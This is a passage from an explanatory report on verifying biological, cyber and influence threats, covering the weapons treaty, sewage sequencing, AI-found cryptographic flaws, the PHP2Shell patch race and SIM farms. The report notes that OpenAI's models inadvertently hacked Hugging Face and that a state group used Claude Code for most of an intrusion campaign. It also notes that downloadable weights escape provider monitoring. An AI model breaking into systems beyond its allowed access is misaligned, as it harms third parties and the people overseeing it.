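Large fermenters, unlike large enrichment plants, have many civilian users. Brewers, yeast makers and manufacturers of vaccines and antibiotics all grow microbes in steel tanks, and a big country has many such factories. This is an extreme case of low distinguishability, because civilian and weapons work use similar research as well as similar equipment. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* warns that vaccine research on anthrax can lead to very similar research on weapons. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes real public health work at a Soviet institute that studied the disease, which developed a vaccine in the 1930s and tested it on more than two million farm animals.

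A biological programme also does not need a large stockpile. The OPCW could look for Syria's missing tonnes of chemicals, but a state that can grow a germ on demand may store very little of it.

Purchases sometimes reveal more than buildings do. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq found that the country had imported tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted having made biological agents. Inspectors did not learn that Iraq had put the agents into weapons until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected a month later. Because Iraq had just lost a war, the inspectors could demand import records that the BWC does not require any government to show.

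### What the treaty has instead of inspectors

The convention has 189 member states and a support office of four people, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). No international organisation implements it. The OPCW, by comparison, has about 500 staff.

Members are supposed to report each year on their high-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks. These reports, which diplomats call *confidence-building measures*, are not legally binding, and fewer than half the members filed one in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence building measures*. The support office has no formal role in analysing them. The most states to file in a single year is 113, but 74 of them kept their reports from the public, according to Georgetown Security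 Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*. Nobody checks whether the reports are accurate. The Soviet Union began filing them in 1987, while Biopreparat was still operating.

A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The council can order an investigation, but any of its five permanent members can veto one. Russia asked the council for an investigation in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

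The UN Secretary-General can also investigate the possible use of biological or chemical weapons at the request of any UN member. This mechanism dates from the 1980s, and the Security Council cannot veto an investigation, though investigators still need permission to enter the country. The UN used it in Syria in 2013, before the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but has never used it for a biological attack. It covers only the use of a weapon, so the UN could not have sent investigators to Biopreparat under it.

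### The inspection agreement that failed in 2001

After the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, the treaty's members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have provided for inspectors. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain facilities, including biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspected violations.

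In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that changes to the wording could not save it. He gave several reasons:

- Inspectors could not tell a weapons programme from lawful work, so visits would not improve verification and might produce false confidence.
- A cheat could simply leave its weapons sites out of the declaration.
- Visits would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk.
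- The protocol could weaken export controls, because some members wanted to use it to challenge them.

Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, replied that it did not have to catch every cheat. They argued that a state hiding a programme inside a declared vaccine plant would have to prepare a cover story, train its staff to repeat it and worry about every visit. The draft also let members demand investigations of undeclared sites. In response to concerns about secrets, supporters pointed out that the chemical industry already accepted inspections.

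Critics suspected another motive when the *New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects that September. In one, officials had built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial goods to learn whether intelligence agencies could detect one. The United States said the work was defensive, but it would have been awkward to declare.

The talks on the protocol required consensus, so one government's refusal was enough to end them. American policy on routine visits outlasted the Bush administration. Under President Biden, *U.S. Approach to the Working Group* (2023) argued that tens of thousands of facilities have relevant equipment or germs and that any future organisation could visit very few of them. If there were 20,000 such facilities and inspectors made about 240 visits a year, as the OPCW does to industrial sites, each facility would be visited about once every 83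 years.

That calculation is less damaging to the 2001 draft than it looks, because the draft covered only the most relevant kinds of facility. The point about undeclared sites is stronger, because random visits to declared vaccine plants might well have made Biopreparat's work harder but would not have reached a closed military compound. The American paper favours investigations when one state has specific evidence against another, which would fit the Sverdlovsk case better. However, the chemical convention already has such a procedure, and no state has used it.

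### Where the talks stand now

In 2022 the members agreed to discuss verification again and set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Verification gained unexpected support in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reported no further action by early December. He advised diplomats to treat the speech as a sign of political interest, because no expert he knew of expected AI to verify the convention alone.

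CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account of the August 2026 talks, shows how limited the change has been. American delegates raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the text on verification. Iran and Russia had objected to the draft's general direction in earlier sessions. The hardest dispute was about trade. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refused export licences, but exporters insist on making those decisions themselves. The same disagreement troubled the 2001 negotiations.

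By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure overstates their progress, because all agreement is provisional until every member accepts the whole document. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

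The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with the report unfinished. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged delegates to agree that week. The draft would create one body to review new science and another to help poorer members with biology and public health. It would also set up another working group on verification, but the treaty will still have no inspectors even if the members adopt everything at their 2027 conference.

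### Looking for germs in sewage

If nobody notices the laboratory or its purchases, the disease is the last physical sign left to detect. Doctors may recognise a strange illness, but only after people feel sick enough to see a doctor and someone orders the right test.

Sewage can reveal an infection sooner. Many viruses, including the one that causes COVID-19, leave genetic material in the faeces of people they infect, sometimes even when those people have no symptoms. One sample from a treatment plant therefore covers a whole community, including people who never take a test. *SARS-CoV-2 Wastewater Genomic Surveillance* (2023) reports that researchers have found variants in sewage that they rarely saw in patient samples.

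Most wastewater laboratories look for particular germs with a test that copies a known stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. The test is cheap and sensitive, but it misses any germ that nobody thought to test for. *Metagenomic sequencing* doesn't require choosing the germs in advance. A machine reads billions of short genetic fragments from everything in the sample, and software estimates where they came from. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed doing this continuously around the world and looking for any sequence whose share of the total was growing exponentially, as it would if a virus were spreading.

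### How many people have to be infected first

Nearly all the genetic fragments in sewage come from harmless bacteria, so a new virus is hard to detect until many people have it. In *Inferring the Sensitivity of Wastewater Metagenomic Sequencing* (2023), Grimm and colleagues compared sequencing data from four studies with local infection rates. They estimated that when 1% of a population catches COVID-19 in a week, the virus accounts for between 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ of the fragments. The range is wide partly because sewers differ and laboratories process samples differently.

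To see what this means for a warning, suppose a laboratory reads a billion fragments a week:

10⁹ × 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ = 240 fragments of the virus

10⁹ × 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.38 fragments, so probably none

Suppose also that the software needs 100 fragments to raise an alarm. In the best case, it would do so once about 0.4% of people caught the virus in a single week. If infections double every week, the total so far is about twice the latest week's number, so roughly 0.8% of the population would have had the virus by then, or about 8,000 people in a city of a million. If collecting, sequencing and checking the sample took ten days, the total would pass 22,000 before anyone was alerted. In the worst case, sequencing a billion fragments would not be nearly enough.

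The 100 fragments, the doubling time and the ten days are illustrative, and better methods can improve the results. A laboratory that reads ten times as many fragments can notice an outbreak at about a tenth of the size, but this costs more. Laboratories can also use chemical "bait" to pull out the fragments they care about. Grimm and colleagues estimated that, for a system meant to detect a virus like the one behind COVID-19 before 0.01% of people had caught it, bait would cut the cost by a factor of 24 to 29. But bait works only for viruses similar to those it was designed to catch, which makes it less useful against a new one.

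### The programmes now running

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a national wastewater monitoring system since 2020. It collects results from more than a thousand places, mostly tests for known germs. The agency also tests nasal swabs from volunteers at international airports and wastewater from aircraft, which can catch a foreign outbreak as it arrives. The non-profit SecureBio and its university partners sequence sewage from several American cities without choosing a target in advance. In Britain, the UK Health Security Agency began a pilot called mSCAPE that gathers similar sequencing data from hospital patients. A revised European Union law, in force since January 2025, requires member states to decide which germs to look for in urban wastewater.

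Sewage monitoring is poorly suited to detecting diseases that do not spread between people. An anthrax attack would infect its victims at about the same time, and most would be in hospital before a laboratory finished sequencing the sewage samples. The United States set up BioWatch in 2003 to detect such attacks, using air filters in more than 30 cities. Staff collect the filters and test them for a short list of germs, so detecting a release can take up to a day and a half.

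All of these systems work only after an attack, so they can only speed up the response, for example by giving laboratories an earlier start on tests and vaccines. Other countries benefit only if the first country to detect the outbreak shares what it finds. Members of the World Health Organization are negotiating a system for sharing dangerous germs and their genetic sequences, and they now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

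### Finding out who did it

Detecting a germ does not show where it came from. In 2016, researchers sequenced anthrax from two Sverdlovsk autopsies and found no sign of genetic engineering. The strain looked like a natural Russian one, so the genome alone was consistent with the story that tainted meat caused the outbreak. The map of cases, the wind direction and the autopsies showed that the bacteria came from the compound.

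Investigators have never settled whether an anthrax epidemic in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was natural or deliberate. It infected more than 10,000 people around 1979, during a civil war. People who suspect an attack cite the timing and the fact that neighbouring countries reported nothing similar. *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic* sets out evidence for a natural origin: about 95% of the cases doctors saw were ordinary skin infections, and penicillin cured most patients. More than four decades later, the argument still depends largely on how unusual the pattern of disease was.

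Genetics can narrow the search for a source when investigators have good samples for comparison. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI matched it to a flask in a US Army laboratory and concluded that a scientist there, Bruce Ivins, was responsible. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The FBI also relied on records of who had worked in the laboratory and when, which it could obtain because the laboratory was American. A foreign government can refuse such access. WHO's advisers on the origin of COVID-19 said in 2025 that they could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not provided the information they requested.

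Software may help trace an engineered germ to the laboratory that made it, because laboratories have habits in how they assemble DNA. *Analysis of the First Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which the best programs picked the right laboratory about four times in five from more than a thousand candidates. However, all of those laboratories had deposited samples in a public collection, which a secret weapons programme would not do.

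### What AI adds on each side

In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that AI, cheaper DNA and automated laboratories are giving new groups abilities that only state programmes once had. If they are right, monitors may also have fewer defectors to learn from, because software would let programmes run with smaller staffs. Defectors were the monitors' best source on the Soviet programme.

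AI can help analyze sewage for signs of an outbreak. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 1.5 trillion DNA and RNA letters from wastewater, mainly from cities in California and Missouri. A model that has learned what sewage normally contains may be able to flag unusual fragments. It could shorten the analysis and reduce false alarms, but it cannot find a virus whose fragments are not in the sample.

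AI could also help check states' annual reports. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests using software to compare them with budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers, and to pass anything odd to a human analyst. One possible sign is a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov correctly guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals.

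Such a system would scrutinize open countries most, because they publish the most. It might repeatedly flag a democracy with hundreds of public research grants and never flag a state that releases almost nothing. The article recommends a voluntary one-year trial using public records and the reports that states already file, with a chance for each government to respond before anyone draws conclusions. The trial could expose careless reporting and help diplomats ask better questions. But a government running another Biopreparat could keep it out of the data, because that government would write its own report and decide which other records to publish.

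## Cyberattacks: AI that finds flaws in software and encryption

Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings, but a group that attacks computers may have nothing useful for them to photograph. The group needs a few laptops, an internet connection and knowledge of a weakness in someone else's system. AI models have become very good at finding such weaknesses.

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program, or in the mathematics it relies on, that lets outsiders do something its makers never intended. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a *patch* is the correction that the makers send to users. Looking for vulnerabilities is ordinary, lawful work, and an observer usually can't tell a defender who wants to write a patch from an attacker who wants to break in until one of them acts.

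### A discovery made by calculation

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were not publishing their methods.

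Much online security depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product may take longer than anyone could wait. Mathematicians have not proved that the problems behind today's encryption are hard. They believe this because decades of attempts to find a shortcut have failed, but a single good idea could still reveal one.

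Looking for such a shortcut requires no special materials or deliveries. The data centres that run AI models are easy to see, but they look the same from the outside whether a model is working on cryptography or helping with homework. The public learned of the discovery because its finders announced it.

Even Britain, a close US ally with a highly capable intelligence service, had to be told of the discovery. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

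A mathematical discovery can stay secret for decades, but secrecy does not stop others from making the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, worked out a method of encryption based on multiplying primes. Three academics found the same method independently in 1977, and it became known as RSA, after their initials. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997.

The companies made that second point in defence of their research, arguing that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this work and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, but the history of RSA supports their argument.

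Outsiders still know very little about the findings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Without those details, rumours spread, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and Whitehouse said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

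Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. In late November, Anthropic published papers on possible weaknesses in two newer algorithms, which the companies say are unrelated to the secret findings. This pattern is sensible, but it means outsiders can check only the least important results and have to trust officials about the rest.

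Someone who exploited such a weakness could also go unnoticed. During the Second World War, Britain read large numbers of German messages while Germany kept using the same type of cipher machine. An eavesdropper today can copy encrypted traffic and decrypt it later on its own computers, where the sender can't see this happening. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes a 2 December advisory in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

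Nobody can watch for the calculation, so the practical response is to replace the vulnerable mathematics. The replacements, called *post-quantum* standards, were designed to resist future quantum computers, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, though Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The new standards cannot protect messages that someone has already copied.

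### The race to fix PHP

Flaws in software differ from flaws in mathematics because software makers can often fix them within weeks, and an attacker usually has to contact the victim's computer to exploit them. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, set off a race to fix them before attackers could exploit them. The flaws, which security researchers called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a website's server.

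Developers had seen the first signs of one flaw in 2024, after an outside audit. They did not know of a practical way to exploit it. Every proposed fix risked breaking other software, and the small security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a "structural failure".

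AI made the problem urgent. The foundation, a non-profit that funds work on PHP, had the language scanned with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The security company Calif began an audit on 30 July under an OpenAI programme, and on 11 August it reported that an attacker could use the old flaw to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and another company, Wiz, reported it on 24 August.

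The foundation then worked on a fix in private and gave it to some large distributors early. The table shows how the two sides progressed.

| 2026 | Repair | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **11 August** | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw | None known |
| **17 October** | Fix still secret | Amazon's sensors record the first known attempts |
| **20 October** | Details leak online | People begin trying to build exploits from them |
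| **21 October** | PHP releases the fix a day early | Attempts rise from thousands to hundreds of thousands within two hours |
| **26 October** | Patching continues | Attacks have succeeded on a researcher's decoy servers |
| **29 October** | Deadline for US federal agencies to patch | Security firms report a small number of real break-ins |

The leak had more than one cause. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit, and that the foundation accused a software distributor, Chainguard, of releasing the fix early, which let attackers study it. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) still concludes that the secrecy "largely held", which is fair for most of the ten weeks but not for the last two days.

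The near-simultaneous reports in August are worrying because a flaw that several friendly teams can find is one that a hostile team can find too. Suppose hostile groups discover a given flaw at an average rate of r times a year, and the repair takes T years. The chance that at least one of them finds it before the fix is

1 − e^(−rT)

PHP's repair took 71 days. If attackers discover such a flaw once a year on average, the chance that they find it before a repair that long is finished is about 18%. If AI raised the rate to once a month, the chance would be about 90%, though cutting the repair time to two weeks would then lower it to 37%. These rates are only illustrations, but they show why repair has to get faster as searching gets easier. Whittaker thinks the attackers Amazon noticed on 17 October had either stolen details of the flaws or found the flaws themselves.

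Fixing vulnerabilities depends on people as well as software. AI tools help PHP's security team check incoming reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Since July, the team has published 15 real vulnerabilities and sorted through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

### What attackers managed to do

Many experts expected mass break-ins, so companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts on its network, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed.

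The flaws were harder to exploit than people had feared, because an attack that worked on one server often failed on another. One researcher recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoys he had set up to be unusually easy targets, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Trail of Bits built a more reliable exploit but did not release it.

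Even specialists had trouble telling attempted attacks from successful ones. The security firm Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report, as Greig recounts in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (2026). Another company, Palo Alto Networks, withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government agency was connected to PHP.

Better evidence of break-ins came at the end of the month. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign that had compromised 24 firewalls, which guard the edge of a network. Two of them appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, where the intruders obtained passwords and a map of the internal network. The US cybersecurity agency,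 CISA, declined to comment.

Dream blamed a Chinese group because it found Chinese-language material and evidence of Chinese tools and AI models. This evidence is suggestive, but people in many countries use Chinese AI models, and an attacker could leave such traces on purpose. Marcus Hutchins, an independent expert, thought the campaign matched a known Chinese group that often attacks such devices.

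Cisco researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the patch. At least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions of PHP so old that its developers no longer fix them.

### Spies with an Anthropic account

In the PHP case, monitors saw the attackers when they reached the victims' servers. An AI company may see attackers earlier if they use its model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its AI programming tool. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

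Anthropic published its findings in November 2025, concluding with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that its model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. The model also gave false results, such as passwords that did not work.

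From its account logs, Anthropic could see one group working on targets in several industries, while a single victim, such as a bank, could see only suspicious visits to its own network. Only Anthropic and those it chose to inform could examine the logs. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for others to check its findings or look for the same intruders.

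The company stopped the campaign after some of the break-ins had happened. A provider also has to act quickly on what it sees, which can be difficult even when its own models cause the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

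### Models that leave no log with the provider

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users have to send their requests to the company, which can record them. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy without sending the company any requests, so it has no log of that use to examine and no account to close.

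The largest downloadable models need expensive servers, but many firms and universities own such machines, and others can rent them. Rental companies know who their customers are but don't normally monitor what their customers' programs do. Export controls offer little help once people have copied the model file.

Dream's investigation shows that who holds records of an AI-enabled attack depends on where the model runs. It found that Claude Code had been installed, and that the attacker had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, whose makers publish weights. The makers may have records if the attacker used their online services, but if it ran its own copies, the only logs would be on machines it controlled. Dream learned about the campaign by recovering some of the attacker's files, which monitors can't count on being able to do.

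Monitoring by providers is still useful because the best closed models are some months ahead of the best downloadable ones. During those months, people who want the strongest tools have to use them through a provider that may be monitoring them, and defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws. But each new downloadable model lets people use abilities without oversight that providers could previously monitor.

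### Traffic, victims and broken machines

When there is no provider log, monitors can look for the attack on the network. Internet companies see enormous amounts of traffic, and researchers run decoy servers to attract attackers. By the morning of 26 October, one group's decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 PHP2Shell requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries.

Network monitoring works best against flaws that defenders already know about, much like wastewater tests that look for particular germs. Software can also flag unusual behaviour, but a careful intruder may look like an ordinary employee logging in. Tracing the traffic may lead only to a computer that the attacker has hijacked in another country.

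Often only the victim can tell whether an attack succeeded. Some victims never notice, and others keep quiet to protect their reputation. European Union law requires many important companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The warning can help other potential victims, but the 24 hours start only once the company knows something is wrong.

Physical damage is the easiest sign to see. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran replaced roughly 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors noticed the unusual number of replacements but did not know the reason. Security researchers later found Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, and worked out that it could make centrifuges destroy themselves. A cyberattack was probably under way while inspectors were monitoring the plant in person and with cameras,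 but they could see only the damaged machines.

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Investigators concluded that the intruders had been inside the power companies' systems for at least six months. For most of that time, the intrusion produced no visible physical signs, and the attack had already succeeded by the time the power went out.

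AI may shorten the time between a break-in and the damage, leaving defenders fewer chances to notice an intruder. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### Controlling the sale of hacking tools

Since nobody can reliably see the tools in use, some governments have tried to control who may buy them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an informal group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added *intrusion software* to these controls, roughly defined as programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or make the machine follow outside commands. They were responding to evidence that European companies had sold spying tools to repressive governments.

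The control covers the products that create, deliver or operate intruding programs, and the knowledge needed to develop them, but not the programs themselves. The restriction on knowledge alarmed security researchers, who explain flaws to colleagues and software makers in other countries every day. They feared they would need a government licence to send a detailed warning abroad, while criminals would ignore the rule.

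Objections grew when the US Commerce Department published a strict draft of its own rule in May 2015. The draft received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty. The department dropped the draft and went back to the other members to renegotiate.

In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States' version of the control took effect in March 2022, with further exceptions for security work. The PHP case suggests that the researchers were right to insist, because Calif, OpenAI and Wiz reported the flaws to a project with developers in several countries, and waiting for export licences could have delayed the repair.

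The control has had some effect on companies that sell spying tools openly. In 2016, Italy revoked a general licence that had let the Milan firm Hacking Team export its products widely. But the control has the same weaknesses as the nuclear and chemical export groups. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and important suppliers, including Israel and China, are outside the group. Israel's defence ministry approved foreign sales of Pegasus, the phone-spying program made by NSO Group.

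The rule is also a poor fit for AI because it applies to products designed specially for intrusion, while general-purpose models that can find flaws have many other uses. A rule broad enough to cover these models would raise the researchers' original objection again on a much larger scale, because defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the market in commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice, which more than 20 governments support. These governments promise to oversee their own use of such tools, regulate sellers and avoid buying from irresponsible ones. Several countries with important hacking industries have not endorsed the code.

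Its most promising idea is for governments to use their power as customers. Spy agencies and police forces are the main buyers of these tools, so a seller that lost their contracts would lose much of its business. This works only as long as buyers need specialised sellers, and AI may reduce that need by helping more governments and criminal groups find flaws themselves.

### Can anyone verify a promise not to attack?

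Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in their "dead zone", and the three episodes show why. An inspector looking for banned software would have to search the computers of armies, intelligence agencies and private companies. The search would expose their other secrets, and an owner could still hide a copy on a memory stick. A state also can't safely show inspectors its exploits, as it can its missiles. Once the other side sees how an exploit works, it can patch the flaw and make the exploit useless.

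Some people who accept this conclude that cyber arms control is impossible, but others argue, as Vaynman and Volpe do for military AI, that states can restrict behaviour without counting weapons. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage critical infrastructure that another country's public depends on or attack its emergency computer response teams. They should also help with investigations and encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly.

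On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow these norms. Hackers cut off power in Ukraine the same day, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack. Russia denies such accusations. The norms have no inspectors, no agreed way to decide who is responsible for an attack and no penalties. States agreed in 2025 to set up a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, but it cannot verify compliance either.

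A ban on attacking certain targets is easier to check than a ban on certain programs, because an attack on a hospital or a power grid eventually becomes visible. But that happens late, and preparation for such an attack can look like spying, which the norms do not clearly prohibit. In February 2024, American agencies said that hackers working for China had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the aim was to cause disruption in a future crisis. China denied the accusation. Because the intruders had not damaged anything, the accusation depended on judging their intent.

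The best-known practical test is the promise Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015 that their governments would not hack companies to steal secrets for the benefit of their own businesses. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by China-based groups, which provided a rough outside check on the promise. However, the fall had begun about a year before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Private monitors could follow the general trend, but they could not prove why it changed or force either side to comply.

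Joint investigation could make such promises more credible. In 2017, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed an international body of independent experts who would examine major attacks and publish their conclusions. They wanted to exclude governments so that no state could control the findings. Such a body could have compared the conflicting reports about PHP. It would still need evidence from victims and providers, and intelligence agencies would rarely reveal how they knew who was responsible. An accused state could also refuse to cooperate, as states do after suspicious outbreaks of disease.

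Agreements on fast repair have the strongest case because outsiders can measure some of the results. Many servers reveal which version of a program they run, and researchers used such information to estimate the scale of the PHP problem within a day. Internet companies can also count how many connections use post-quantum encryption. Governments could commit to patching public systems by a deadline, paying for the upkeep of widely used free software, and warning one another about serious flaws. Monitors could check at least the patching without seeing military secrets.

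Fixing flaws helps even if a rival cheats, since a patched server is safer no matter who attacks it. But governments have a reason to keep some of the flaws they discover secret, because their spies want to use them. The United States has a formal process for deciding which ones to disclose. China requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, which outside experts fear gives its intelligence agencies early access. If a government promised to disclose every flaw it found, other countries could count the ones it reported but not the ones it kept secret.

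## Influence operations: fake accounts and SIM farms

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people believe or how they vote while hiding who is behind it. Its messages work best when they seem to come from ordinary people, so the organisers often need many accounts. Many online services send a code to a new user's phone number before opening an account, and most numbers depend on a SIM, the small card that identifies a customer to a mobile network. A *SIM farm*, a set of machines that hold hundreds or thousands of these cards, is one of the few physical signs of online deception.

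### What police found in New York and Latvia

In September 2025, the U.S. Secret Service (2025) announced that it had dismantled a network of SIM farms around New York as world leaders gathered there for the UN General Assembly. Agents investigating phone threats against senior American officials had found more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards, most of them within 35 miles of the meeting. The agency said that the equipment could also have disabled mobile phone towers, and that early analysis showed foreign state actors communicating with people already known to law enforcement.

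The announcement did not mention influence operations, and much of what it did claim remains unproved. Chen and Walker (2025) reported in *How 'SIM farms' like the one found near the UN* that agents had arrested nobody and thought a foreign state was "possibly" responsible. HSToday's *Homeland Security Uncovers Massive Expansion of Telecom Plot* reported that investigators later found another 200,000 SIM cards in New Jersey but had still made no arrests.

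The security researcher Robert Graham thought the network was an ordinary criminal operation that one person could have run. 404 Media's *The SIM Farm Hardware Seized by the Secret Service* points out that the agency released no evidence of a plan to disrupt the UN meeting, and that ticket resellers use similar machines. A SIM farm is easy to recognise once someone enters the room, but the equipment does not show what the owner wanted the numbers for.

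European police closed a SIM farm on 10 October 2025, seizing 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards in Latvia and arresting seven suspects, according to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025). The service offered phone numbers from more than 80 countries, and investigators estimate that people used it to open almost 50 million accounts. That is about 1,250 accounts per seized card, though the operators had probably used many other cards before the raid. The State Police of Latvia, in *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel”*, counted at least 3,200 victims of online fraud and stressed that the suspects were innocent until proven guilty. Neither agency said that any of the accounts had spread political messages.

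Finding a SIM farm often doesn't lead investigators to its operators, who may be in another country. HSToday's *ICE HSI Dismantles ‘SIM Farms’ in Nationwide Cyber Fraud Crackdown* reports that since 2024 one American agency has disrupted 68 farms and seized more than 500,000 SIM cards. Its investigations led to one criminal arrest and 11 administrative arrests.

### How much influence work needs the hardware

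The clearest evidence linking SIM farms to propaganda comes from Ukraine. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU shuts down bot farm network with 200,000-user audience* describes disinformation cells in nine regions, where searches of homes and offices turned up 5,000 SIM cards. Ukrinform's *Bot farm supplying fake accounts to Russian intelligence uncovered in Zhytomyr* reports that police in Zhytomyr detained a man they accuse of selling Russia more than 3,000 fake accounts a month.

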